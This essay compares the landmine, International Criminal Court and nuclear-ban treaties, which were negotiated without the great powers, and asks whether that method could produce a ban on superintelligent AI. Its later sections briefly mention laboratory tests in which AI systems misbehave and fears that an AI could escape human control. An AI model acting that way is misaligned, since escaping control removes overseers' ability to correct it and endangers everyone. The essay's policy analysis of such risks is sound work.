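# Weapons bans made without the major powers, and whether they could be a model for banning dangerous AI

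## The three treaties and what they have in common

Coalitions of smaller states and campaign groups made the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court of 1998 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017 without the consent of several of the world's most powerful countries. The United States, Russia, China and Israel belong to none of the three. Some people who worry about advanced AI see these treaties as a model. They reason that if most of the world could outlaw landmines over the objections of the United States, Russia and China, perhaps it could outlaw the most dangerous kinds of AI in the same way.

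### What each treaty does

The Mine Ban Treaty, also known as the Ottawa Convention, covers mines that explode when a person steps on them or comes near. A state that joins is legally bound never to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer such mines, or help anyone else do so. It must destroy its stocks within four years and clear its mined land within ten, though the other parties can vote to extend the deadline for clearing. Governments adopted the text in Oslo on 18 September 1997, and it became binding on its parties in 1999.

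Human Rights Watch (2026), which co-founded the campaign for the mine ban treaty, counted 162 parties in November 2026. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had recently joined, while Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had left. The count still includes Ukraine, which announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the treaty while fighting Russia, but Human Rights Watch holds that the treaty does not allow this. Another 35 states are not parties, including China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States, according to the French news site Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026).

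Governments adopted the Rome Statute on 17 July 1998 to create a permanent court in The Hague, which has existed since 2002 (The Independent, *What to know about the International Criminal Court as annual meeting lays out challenges*, 2025). The court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression when national courts are unable or unwilling to act. The statute bans no class of weapon, but it belongs beside the other two treaties because a similar coalition made it in a similar way. It also adds criminal liability before an international court, whereas the two weapons treaties only oblige each member to punish offenders at home.

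Israel National News' *Trump's campaign against ICC gains Momentum as Tajikistan moves to leave* (2026) put the court's membership at 125 states in November 2026. That number will probably fall, because seven members have given notice that they are leaving: Niger, Burkina Faso, Mali, Chad, Venezuela, Nauru (which now calls itself Naoero) and Tajikistan. A withdrawal takes effect only after a year, so all seven still have the duties of members. Niger deposited its notice on 18 June 2026, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Parliamentarians urge Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali to stay in the International Criminal Court* (2026), and Tajikistan followed on 20 November. If all seven leave and no state joins, the court will have 118 members by the end of 2027. Governments sometimes change their minds, however. Hungary was due to leave on 2 June 2026 but cancelled its withdrawal on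 29 May, according to the United Nations' notice *Hungary* (2026).

The *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* forbids its parties to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let another country station them on their soil. States adopted it on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*. It entered into force on 22 January 2021. By early December 2026, when its first review conference ended, it had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed without ratifying, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference.

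Some great powers joined some of these treaties. Britain and France joined the mine ban and the court but refused the nuclear ban.

The two weapons treaties come out of the humanitarian disarmament movement, which starts from the harm weapons do to people, whereas older arms control started from the military balance between states. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), also credits the movement with treaties on cluster munitions and the arms trade. The two weapons treaties have similar texts. Both open their prohibitions with the words "never under any circumstances", and both rule out reservations, which are declarations by which a state opts out of part of a treaty as it joins. In both preambles, the drafters paid tribute to the Red Cross and to campaign groups, which is unusual for a disarmament treaty.

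### How a treaty binds a state

Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state can sign a treaty without becoming a party to it. If the treaty requires ratification, as all three of these do, signing only obliges the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The 26 countries that have signed but not ratified the nuclear ban are in this position. A signatory consents to a treaty's full obligations by later ratifying it. A state that never signed can consent in one step, called accession.

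Lebanon joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2026. Its Council of Ministers approved accession in January, and the government deposited the paperwork with the United Nations on 1 May (Human Rights Watch, *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Under Article 17, the treaty took effect for Lebanon on 1 November, the first day of the sixth month after the deposit. The treaty's deadlines run from that date. Lebanon must send the United Nations a first report on its mines by the end of April 2027, destroy any stocks by November 2030, and clear its minefields by November 2036, or later if it gets an extension.

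A treaty also needs enough ratifications to enter into force. The mine ban required 40 and the nuclear ban 50, from any states. Making a ban without the major powers depends on this rule, because no single state can then block the treaty by refusing to ratify. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 instead requires ratification by 44 named states. Several of them, including the United States and China, have never ratified, so three decades later it is still not in force.

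The drawback is that such a treaty binds only the states that join it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent, and Article 35 requires that consent to be express and in writing. A majority of states, however large, therefore cannot bind a country that refuses. Russia, for example, does not break the Mine Ban Treaty, which it has not joined, when it lays antipersonnel mines, though it may well break other laws of war.

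Article 38 preserves one exception, which is that a treaty rule can become customary international law and so bind states that never signed the treaty. Custom develops from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. It forms slowly, however, and most international lawyers hold that a state can escape a new customary rule by objecting persistently while it develops. The nuclear-armed states have opposed the nuclear ban from the beginning.

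The court is a different kind of partial exception, because it claims jurisdiction over crimes committed on the territory of states that have accepted its authority, whatever the suspect's nationality. On that basis, its judges have issued arrest warrants for Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu, even though Russia and Israel have no obligations to it as states. According to Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026), some member states have floated proposals to limit that jurisdiction, under pressure from American sanctions.

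### Treaties that the major powers did join

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, by contrast, divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China had all tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, and the treaty sets no deadline for them to give up their weapons. Every other member renounces nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. In return, these members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment, in Article VI, that all parties will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty came to include the five major powers because it committed them to stopping the spread of weapons they already had.

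Many countries without nuclear weapons came to feel that the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT were not keeping their side of the bargain. According to the Arms Control Association, that frustration is a large part of why the nuclear ban exists. Supporters of the ban also point to a gap in the law. Until 2021, according to the briefing *How the TPNW Works*, nuclear weapons were the only weapons of mass destruction without a global ban treaty, since the NPT stops new countries from making them but does not prohibit possession or use for everyone. The ban closes this gap by setting one rule for all countries. A nuclear-armed state can join if it takes its weapons out of operation at once and destroys them on a binding timetable.

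The nuclear powers reply that the ban undermines the NPT, because governments could "forum shop", choosing whichever set of rules suits them. This objection looks weak given the ban's text. Its parties call the NPT the "cornerstone" of disarmament in its preamble, and Article 3 requires them to keep at least the inspection agreements they already have. All of them are also NPT members. The complaint that the ban draws attention away from other disarmament efforts is harder to test.

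A ban that sets the same rule for every country can include the major powers. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 each outlaw an entire class of weapon, and the United States, Russia and China belong to both. The powers were more or less ready to give up these weapons (the United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969), yet the Soviet Union still ran a secret biological weapons programme while it was a member. It is much less clear that any government at the front of AI development thinks it could do without its position.

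### How a norm spreads

A treaty does not bind states that stay outside it. Campaigners still put decades of work into treaties that the main offenders will not join, because they think a treaty can change what counts as acceptable and so affect governments that never ratified it. The standard account of how this happens is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and argue that norms pass through a life cycle of three stages.

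The first stage is emergence. Campaigners, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade a first group of governments that a widely tolerated practice is wrong. For landmines, this stage lasted roughly from 1992, when a handful of organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, to the end of 1996, when the UN General Assembly urged all states to pursue a binding ban.

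Once enough states have adopted a norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins. Other governments then join partly because many already have, and because staying out damages their standing. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Support for a mine ban reached that level, some 60 states, in May 1997. The Cambodian Mine Action Centre (CMAC) reports in *Anti-Personnel Landmines* that 122 governments had signed the treaty by the end of the year.

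Internalisation is the last stage, when people follow the norm out of habit and hardly anyone argues about it. The norm against landmines is only partly internalised. Human Rights Watch reports that 157 of the treaty's 162 parties say they hold no stocks. But five European governments left when they felt threatened by Russia, and their parliaments would not have debated a fully internalised norm.

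Finnemore and Sikkink argue that even when powerful states violate a norm, we can tell it exists because governments feel they have to explain themselves. In the 1990s, the United States kept its landmines in South Korea but repeatedly gave reasons why it needed them. Without a norm against mines, they argue, it would have had nothing to justify. This is a sensible test of whether a norm exists, but it doesn't measure the norm's effects, and Finnemore and Sikkink are careful to keep the two separate.

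The theory is also much better at describing how successful norms spread than at predicting which new ones will. It generalises from past cases, and those it relies on most, such as women's suffrage and the end of slavery, are mostly norms that succeeded.

Scholars disagree about how much great powers' resistance matters. The usual view is that a norm emerges either with their backing or despite their opposition. Margarita Petrova, who studied the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, argues that a norm can also take off because of that opposition. Finnemore and Sikkink are more cautious. They call some states "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, and they think the decision of Britain and France, both mine producers, to support the landmine ban in 1997 may have been essential to the norm's rapid spread.

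### The question for AI

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. Those who want to prohibit it generally argue that building it before anyone knows how to control it would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. This idea has some precedent in treaty law, since the parties to the nuclear ban wrote in their preamble that nuclear weapons have "grave implications for human survival".

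How much good a partial ban does depends on the weapon. Landmines do their harm locally, so a country that gives them up and clears its fields makes its own people safer, whatever Russia or the United States decides. A landmine treaty can therefore still save many lives and limbs even when major powers stay out. Their absence matters far more for the nuclear ban. None of its 75 parties has a nuclear arsenal to destroy, and even the broadly sympathetic Arms Control Association concedes that the treaty by itself will not eliminate any warheads.

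Superintelligence would be an even more extreme case, if the fears about it are right. A single developer in one country outside the treaty could harm everyone, including the treaty's members. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, which have stayed out of all three treaties and would be the critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's terms.

If the states most able to do the harm stay out of a ban on dangerous AI, the members' own abstention would do little to protect them. The ban's value would have to come from its effect on the outsiders: through stigma (the reputational cost of doing what many states have declared unacceptable), the companies and suppliers they depend on, the threat of prosecution, or preparation for an agreement that they would eventually join. The parties to the nuclear ban are already trying a small version of this. At their conference in December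 2026, which no nuclear-armed state attended, they called on those states to prevent AI from replacing human control of nuclear weapons.

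## How the treaties were negotiated without the major powers' consent

Between 1991 and 1997, the landmine campaign developed most of the method people have in mind when they propose a ban without the great powers. Campaigners collected evidence of harm and argued that it outweighed any military use. A core group of governments then left the forum where one state could block them, set a deadline, and wrote a treaty under rules that allowed a vote. Diplomats call this the Ottawa Process. Supporters of the International Criminal Court took several of the same steps at about the same time, and nuclear campaigners later copied them deliberately.

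### Counting the injured

In March 1991, the orthopaedic surgeon and epidemiologist James Cobey flew to Cambodia with a small team to measure how many people landmines had injured. He went through surgical logbooks in government, charity and Red Cross hospitals, talked to nurses, and collected about two years of figures, which he scaled up using estimates of the number of hospitals and the size of the population. In Physicians for Human Rights' *Our Work Isn't Finished Yet*, he recalls estimating that one in every 236 Cambodians had stepped on a mine and reached a hospital. The extrapolation is crude, but its most obvious gap makes the figure too low, because surgical logbooks leave out people who died in the fields.

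That September, the team published its findings and a review of the law in Human Rights Watch's *The Coward's War* (1991). The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons, had a protocol that allowed landmines but limited how armies could use them. The team concluded that this protocol had failed to protect civilians. The team also reported some 35,000 Cambodian amputees and, according to Physicians for Human Rights' *Cambodia*, made the first call for a comprehensive ban. Six organisations then founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Its coordinator, Jody Williams, recalled in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1999) that most governments and armed forces called a ban utopian.

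Casualty figures alone could not settle the argument, because armies replied that they needed the mines. In January 1994, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) convened military experts, who unanimously agreed that the mine was a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative. The ICRC still called for a total ban the next month, and later commissioned a study of how well the mines had worked in practice.

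Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had advised the UN on mine clearance, wrote most of the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996). He looked at 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which antipersonnel mines had played a major role in the outcome. A minefield needed constant observation and covering fire to be much use, and it injured the soldiers who laid it and limited where they could move. Attacking infantry had sometimes advanced through the mines and accepted the losses. Even professional armies rarely marked and mapped their minefields as their own doctrine required. Blagden also reported that a mine cost about $3 to buy and between $200 and $1,000 to clear, and that in 1994 UN teams removed some 85,000 mines while fighters laid between two and five million new ones.

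The study had obvious weaknesses. The ICRC had already taken a side when it commissioned the work, and Blagden used no classified material. The study also judged mines by whether they had changed the outcome of a war, a test many useful weapons would fail. But the other side had no comparable evidence, as Blagden could find no systematic study by any army of whether antipersonnel mines had done what their users expected. By August 1997, 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed the conclusions in a personal capacity, and a diplomat could now support a ban without looking naive about war.

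### Leaving the consensus forum

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) revised its landmine protocol between September 1995 and May 1996. They worked by consensus, so any state could block a decision. More than 40 states already favoured a total ban, but the text they adopted on 3 May 1996 still allowed antipersonnel mines, with tighter technical restrictions. The other possible venue for negotiating a ban was the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which had 61 members and also worked by consensus. *From Landmines to Algorithms* (Kamnerdrat, 2026) says the United States, France and Britain preferred that venue because of the consensus rule.

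Canada invited the governments that wanted a ban on anti-personnel landmines to Ottawa in October 1996. Fifty took part fully and 24 observed, and they expected to leave with a plan of action. But in his closing speech, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that had not yet been drafted. In Jody Williams's account for RFK Human Rights, the campaigners cheered while the government delegates sat in silence, and even those who sincerely wanted a ban were horrified.

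Until then, a government could support a ban in principle and blame the consensus rule for the lack of one. Axworthy removed that excuse and gave governments 14 months to show whether their support was sincere. He also took a risk, because only about 50 governments had publicly backed a comprehensive ban, and a poorly attended signing ceremony would have damaged the effort.

Stuart Maslen and Peter Herby, two ICRC lawyers who attended the final negotiations, describe what followed in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998). Within weeks, Austria circulated a first draft that borrowed heavily from the CCW talks and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A core group of committed governments from several regions began meeting informally. In December 1996, the General Assembly voted 157 to none, with ten abstentions, to call for a ban. Austria hosted 111 governments in Vienna in February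 1997 to discuss the draft, and Germany hosted 121 in Bonn in April to argue about verification. Human Rights Watch (2011) describes an intense run of such meetings, some hosted by governments and some by campaigners, many meant more to build the will to sign the treaty than to write its text.

Belgium hosted the most important of these meetings in June. Of the 156 states that came to Brussels, 97 signed a declaration that the treaty must ban the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Only governments that had supported this declaration could vote at the final conference in Oslo, though others could attend as observers. This requirement seems to have mattered at least as much as the voting rule itself, because in most negotiations opponents of a text can take part and weaken it line by line.

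The campaign could name and criticise individual governments, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) could not do because of its neutrality, while the ICRC had lawyers and retired officers whom defence ministries would listen to. In Oslo, the delegations of Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands each included at least one campaigner. Other campaigners worked at home. Kamnerdrat credits the charity Handicap International with stirring up enough anger in France to make the French government abandon its preference for the Conference on Disarmament.

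### The American requests in Oslo

The Oslo conference opened to intense press attention on 1 September 1997, the day after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against landmines. The rules let delegates decide by a two-thirds majority when they failed to reach consensus. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) reports that the president of the conference, Jakob Selebi of South Africa, never held a vote. The rule still changed the bargaining, because Selebi could close an issue by judging where most delegations stood, and a lone objector could not stop him.

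The United States had announced only in August that it would participate fully. It wanted an exception for Korea, a right to withdraw if attacked, and a definition that would keep certain anti-tank systems legal even though they also scattered antipersonnel mines. When the Korean exception failed, American negotiators asked instead to defer some obligations for nine years. The Spokesman-Review calculated that this, added to the ten-year phase-out already in the text, could have delayed full compliance for up to 19 years.

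Australia, Germany and Spain were ready to accept some of the American proposals, but the African delegations were not. They made up about a third of the full participants, enough to block any concession, which needed a two-thirds majority. Several of them, including Angola and Mozambique, had some of the worst minefields in the world. Late in the talks, the Canadian prime minister telephoned President Clinton to explore a deal in which the United States would drop everything except a long delay. The campaign denounced the idea. The United States then withdrew its proposals because it knew it would lose a vote, and the conference adopted the text without them. Axworthy said that the pro-ban states "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*.

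Clinton explained the American refusal to sign the landmine treaty in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (1997). The United States had 37,000 troops in South Korea, he said, facing a North Korean army of a million only 27 miles from Seoul. Its mines there lay in marked fields where no civilians lived, and would slow an invasion until reinforcements arrived. He thought it unfair that the treaty allowed other countries' protected anti-tank mines but not the American design, which self-destructed after a short period. The United States had already destroyed 1.5 million mines and was spending heavily on clearance. He also argued that the problem would continue until the major producers stopped making and selling mines, and that none of them had come to the Oslo talks.

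Korea was a better case for mines than campaigners liked to admit. Blagden's own study listed the rare conditions in which armies had used mines responsibly, among them disciplined forces, a static front and the resources to mark and maintain the fields. The demilitarised zone met several of these. But the study also gave campaigners reason to doubt how much the mines would achieve. A Pentagon spokesman conceded in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* that they would slow an attack until other weapons arrived but would not stop it.

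### The Rome conference

The negotiators of the International Criminal Court stayed inside the United Nations, but they had to reduce the control that the Security Council would have over the court. A 1994 draft by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, required the court to get the Council's permission before prosecuting crimes arising from a conflict that the Council was handling as a threat to peace. Because each of the Council's five permanent members has a veto, any one of them could have kept the court from prosecuting crimes in such a conflict.

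Singapore suggested reversing the default, so that the International Criminal Court could proceed with a case unless the UN Security Council voted to stop it. Each vote would suspend the case for only twelve months, though the Council could renew the suspension. Any permanent member could therefore keep a prosecution going by vetoing the resolution to suspend it. The idea became Article 16 of the Rome Statute.

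By the time the conference opened in Rome on 15 June 1998, a "like-minded group" of about 60 states, including Canada, Germany, Norway, Argentina and South Africa, was pressing for an independent international criminal court. Britain joined the group after its change of government in 1997, so the permanent members of the UN Security Council no longer shared a position. A coalition of campaign groups gave legal help to small delegations and published running counts of governments' positions. These campaigners had less need to prove harm than the landmine campaign did, since the Security Council had created tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda a few years earlier.

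Delegates argued longest about whose consent the court would need. South Korea proposed that it could act if any one of four states accepted its authority: the state where the crime took place, the suspect's state, the victim's state, or the state holding the suspect. The United States wanted the consent of the suspect's own state in every case. Philippe Kirsch, the Canadian diplomat who chaired the main committee, settled on requiring the consent of either the state where the crime took place or the suspect's state. He presented this in a complete text on the last day, when nobody had time to reopen it. India and the United States proposed amendments that evening. Norway moved to take no action on them, and the motion on the American amendment passed by 113 votes to 17, with 25 abstentions.

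The United States then asked for a vote on the whole statute, which passed by 120 to 7, with 21 abstentions. The conference did not record how individual delegations voted, but the United States, China and Israel announced that they had voted against. American negotiators said that a country with some 200,000 troops abroad, often at the request of others, could not expose them to a court it had not joined. They also feared a prosecutor who could open cases on his own initiative and answered to no government. China objected to jurisdiction without a state's consent and to the coverage of civil wars. Israel objected that the list of war crimes included moving civilians into occupied territory, which it thought was aimed at its settlements. India's objections were almost the opposite of Washington's. It abstained because it thought the statute gave the Security Council too much power and because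 it wanted the use of nuclear weapons listed as a crime.

### The nuclear ban

In 2010, the members of the NPT agreed on 22 actions towards nuclear disarmament. Five years later, the campaign group Reaching Critical Will found clear progress on five and limited progress on six. Perkovich (2017), in *The Nuclear Ban Treaty*, concludes that this poor record made some kind of ban treaty nearly inevitable. He does not support the ban, which makes his conclusion more persuasive.

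Norway, Mexico and Austria moved the discussion of nuclear weapons away from military experts by hosting three conferences on the weapons' humanitarian effects, in Oslo in March 2013, Nayarit in February 2014 and Vienna in December 2014. Survivors, doctors, relief agencies and climate scientists addressed the delegates. The Red Cross told them that nobody could give adequate help to the victims of even one nuclear explosion in a city. Scientists presented studies in which a war with a hundred relatively small bombs changed the climate enough to cause a famine affecting more than a billion people. Attendance grew from 127 states to 158 over the three meetings, and at the last one Austria pledged to work to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons.

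According to Perkovich, an underrated effect of the change of subject was that the leaders of the nuclear powers ignored the humanitarian meetings and left them to a few foreign ministry officials, who were poorly prepared to discuss military scenarios. When heads of government take up a question, their defence ministries, armed forces and intelligence agencies study it and insist on their concerns. In his view, the opponents lost a debate they had hardly joined. He also faults the campaigners for avoiding hard cases, such as a small country facing an invasion that its conventional forces could not stop, or a state that secretly kept a few bombs after everyone else had disarmed.

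The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted in December 2016 to open negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban, with 113 states in favour and 48 against or abstaining. Mines Action Canada, a campaign group, describes the meetings as open to all states "and blockable by none". At the Oslo landmine talks in 1997, a government had to endorse the ban in order to vote on it, but this time it did not. Opponents could therefore have come and argued for a weaker text, but no nuclear-armed state took part, not even North Korea, which had supported starting the talks. Opponents may have stayed away partly because attending would have lent the treaty legitimacy and probably not stopped it. If all 48 states that had voted against or abstained had attended and voted no, they would have made up about 30 per cent of the 161 votes, just short of the third needed to block a text under a two-thirds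 rule.

Delegates negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons without the nuclear-armed states. They finished in about four weeks of formal talks and adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one. The vote against came from the Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part. The Dutch parliament had pressed its government to attend, but the government considered the text incompatible with its duties to the alliance.

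The objectors did not see themselves as opposing disarmament. The United States, Britain and France argued that the ban ignored the security conditions that made governments rely on nuclear weapons, and would not eliminate any of those weapons. Japan is the only country ever attacked with nuclear weapons, but it relies on American ones for its defence. It feared that a treaty made without the nuclear powers would deepen the split between them and the countries without nuclear weapons, and also divide the latter among themselves. Perkovich adds that moral pressure works best on democracies, so a ban could make Western voters uneasy about deterrence but leave the Russian and North Korean governments unmoved, which might make disarmament less likely. The campaigners found some of the opposition insulting. Mines Action Canada recalls a British ambassador who suggested in 2016 that the states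 seeking a ban, unlike its opponents, had no security concerns.

### The price of refusing exceptions

The United States was not the only country that wanted an exception to the landmine ban. Britain asked for leniency over remote minefields in the Falkland Islands. One government wanted to keep the right to use mines "under exceptional circumstances". Chile, Finland and Spain wanted far more time to destroy their stocks. Almost any country with a hostile neighbour could have made an argument like the American one about Korea, and if the coalition had accepted one such argument, it would have had to explain why it rejected the next. Refusing them all let the coalition agree quickly on a rule that a soldier could understand.

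The treaty's membership was also weakest where the mines were. The Arms Control Association noted in 1997 that almost three quarters of the expected signatories had no landmine problem. American officials often pointed out that over half the members of the Conference on Disarmament had not committed to signing, and that these countries accounted for at least half of the world's past activity in landmines. The American refusal gave other countries an excuse not to sign. Cobey recalls a meeting in Georgia where generals from the region told him that if the best army in the world would not sign, they would not either. One senior source in Oslo complained to Velin that the loose provisions on definition and verification had cut the treaty off from Russia, China and India.

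Concessions to Washington could have won the coalition one major power at most, and perhaps only its signature without ratification. Delegates in Oslo told Velin that China and Russia would not sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future, however far the others weakened it to suit the United States. American ratification needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, which in 1999 rejected the nuclear test ban that Clinton had signed.

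The Rome conference offers a rough test of the other approach, because the coalition there did make concessions. France joined after obtaining a clause that let new members refuse the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years. The United States also obtained a good deal, including priority for national courts and detailed definitions of the crimes, but still voted no. Clinton signed the statute on the last possible day, 31 December 2000, and the next administration announced in 2002 that it would not ratify it. Concessions can apparently bring in a power that is hesitating over details, but they do little to win over one that objects to the central idea. The nuclear-armed states plainly object to the central idea of a nuclear ban, since a ban on possessing nuclear weapons and threatening to use them leaves no room for deterrence.

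Maslen and Herby also defend majority decisions by arguing that governments traditionally made the laws of war without a consensus rule, and that the CCW's habit of unanimity was a departure. The historical record supports them. Two major powers of the day voted against the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, and several states took decades to ratify the 1925 ban on poison gas, yet most countries have respected both bans, though they covered weapons that armies could do without.

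### Which steps would carry over to AI

Cobey could count amputees, but those who fear advanced AI rely mostly on expert forecasts, laboratory tests in which AI systems misbehave, and incidents that have so far done limited damage. The campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, has already faced this problem. Kamnerdrat argues that opponents can dismiss the campaign as futuristic or alarmist because the harm from these weapons is still anticipated, whereas the harm from landmines was visible.

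Governments seldom ban a weapon before anyone has used it. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* identifies the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons as a major exception. But the parties to the CCW adopted that ban by consensus, with the major powers' agreement, so it is a weaker precedent for a coalition of smaller states. The bans that coalitions have made without those powers, on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, all came after the weapons had killed large numbers of people.

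The nuclear conferences come closest to the case of AI, because the famine that scientists described in Oslo and Vienna had not happened, and delegates still took it seriously as a reason to act. But the forecast concerned a weapon that had destroyed two cities and that governments had tested more than a thousand times. The scientists disagreed about how much soot would rise and how long it would stay in the atmosphere, but nobody doubted that the bombs would explode. AI specialists still disagree about whether a system would escape human control, and how. A public register of AI incidents, with consistent rules for what counts and some measure of how widely people use the systems, would be the closest equivalent to Cobey's logbooks. It would help with harms that are already occurring. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, for instance, links weapons that use AI-based decision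 support to civilian casualties in Gaza. The register would be less useful for judging the risk of extinction, because a long list of small failures is not enough to estimate the odds of a very large one.

Mines Action Canada draws a more hopeful lesson from the history of nuclear weapons. It argues that prohibiting them in 1945 would have been much cheaper, because states took almost 72 years after Hiroshima to adopt a ban, and the world's arsenals grew to over 60,000 weapons in the meantime. That is surely true, but it does not follow that governments would have agreed to a ban. They tried in 1946, when the first resolution of the UN General Assembly supported nuclear disarmament, but the American plan for international control of atomic energy failed soon afterwards.

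The argument about usefulness looks harder still to copy. Blagden's study could make a respectable case that antipersonnel mines hardly affected the outcome of wars. Nobody could make that case about advanced AI, which governments want for their economies and intelligence services as well as their armies. Project Ploughshares calls such technologies "omni-use". It may be possible to defend the narrower claim that an AI its makers cannot control is of no military use to them either, and retired generals might well sign a statement saying so. The governments building such systems would answer that they intend to keep control, and the dispute would again be about the forecasts.

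Campaigners for an AI ban would also find it hard to keep the security establishment out of the discussions, as the nuclear conferences did almost unintentionally, because the large military powers already treat AI as a strategic matter. Humanitarian language might still bring in countries that have no AI industry but would share the consequences of an accident, much as it drew in countries without nuclear weapons that feared fallout and famine.

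Middle powers, meaning states with diplomatic and economic weight that are not dominant military powers, could form a core group for AI now. The Ottawa group was formidable because it pulled Britain and France away from the American position. Kamnerdrat finds that the campaign on autonomous weapons has not persuaded any permanent member of the Security Council, or any major military developer, to give up its preference for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where Russia has used the consensus rule to block progress. He largely blames friction inside the campaign, whose leaders pressed its academic experts to drop arguments about arms races because they moved people less than civilian suffering did. That may have lost the campaign some expert support. A simpler explanation is that the great powers expect to gain far more from autonomous weapons than Britain or France expected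 from landmines. Dropping the arms-race argument would be even stranger in a campaign against superintelligence, since competition between developers is a large part of what people fear.

Changing the forum and deciding by vote are the easiest steps to repeat. Any government can circulate a draft treaty on AI, invite others to a conference and restrict votes to those that accept its aim, as Belgium and Norway did in 1997. The General Assembly can also open negotiations by majority, as it did on nuclear weapons. Making the resulting treaty effective would be harder. If the United States asked for an exception for its own laboratories, the coalition could refuse and keep a clear rule, but it would lose one of the two countries where the leading developers work. If it agreed, the treaty would exempt the work it most needed to cover. Refusing was sensible for landmines, which do their harm locally.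 Neither choice is attractive for AI, and the Rome experience suggests examining closely whether a reluctant power objects to the details of a treaty or to the idea of one.

A deadline would be useful, but even with one, a ban could take years to bind anyone. The mine ban treaty was signed 14 months after Axworthy's challenge but did not take effect until March 1999, some 29 months after the challenge. The Rome Statute took four years from its adoption to enter into force, and the nuclear ban took about four from the General Assembly's mandate. AI systems change a great deal in that time. The Ottawa negotiators also started with a text that others had argued over for years in the CCW, and the weapon was already in every army's manuals. Even so, they tabled at least 57 amendments in Oslo, and the definition of an antipersonnel mine was among the hardest parts to agree on. Drafters of an AI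 treaty would first have to define what they were banning.

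## Defining what is banned

Article 2 of the Mine Ban Treaty defines an antipersonnel mine as one designed to explode from "the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and to injure or kill at least one person. The definition depends on what sets the mine off, not on its size or what its maker calls it. The Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction, is therefore legal when a soldier fires it by remote command but illegal when the soldier connects it to a tripwire. A homemade bomb that explodes when someone steps on it is also banned.

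The nuclear ban lists forbidden acts but doesn't define a nuclear weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals based on their intended use, so the same chemical can be legal in one warehouse and illegal in another. People drafting AI treaties have borrowed from both approaches, but they rely mostly on limiting the computing power used to train a model.

### Landmines and the problem of the second trigger

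The landmine negotiators had to separate antipersonnel mines from vehicle mines, which most armies wanted to keep. Many vehicle mines have an anti-handling device, a second trigger that sets off the mine when someone tries to lift or disarm it. Since a person sets off that trigger, the basic definition might have banned these mines too. The negotiators therefore added that such a device alone does not make a vehicle mine an antipersonnel mine.

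They defined the device fairly tightly. It has to be part of the mine, linked or attached to it, or placed under it, and it has to react when someone tampers with the mine or "otherwise intentionally" disturbs it. The American system that Clinton wanted to protect used separate antipersonnel mines, which did not meet this definition.

The word "intentionally" caused a lasting dispute. Some vehicle mines have anti-handling devices so sensitive that a farmer could set one off by brushing against it. Campaigners, the Red Cross and many member governments hold that such a mine is an antipersonnel mine, whatever its manufacturer calls it. Other members, including Britain, France and Germany, have held that the treaty does not cover vehicle mines at all. Governments have had the same argument about vehicle mines with tripwires and have never settled it. The treaty has survived this dispute because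 nobody disagrees about the status of ordinary antipersonnel mines, which do most of the harm.

### The nuclear ban's list of acts

The nuclear ban could leave out a definition because governments already more or less agree on what a nuclear weapon is. The NPT has no definition either. The hard cases arise before a weapon exists, when a civilian uranium programme starts to turn into a weapons programme, and the NPT's inspectors already watch for that.

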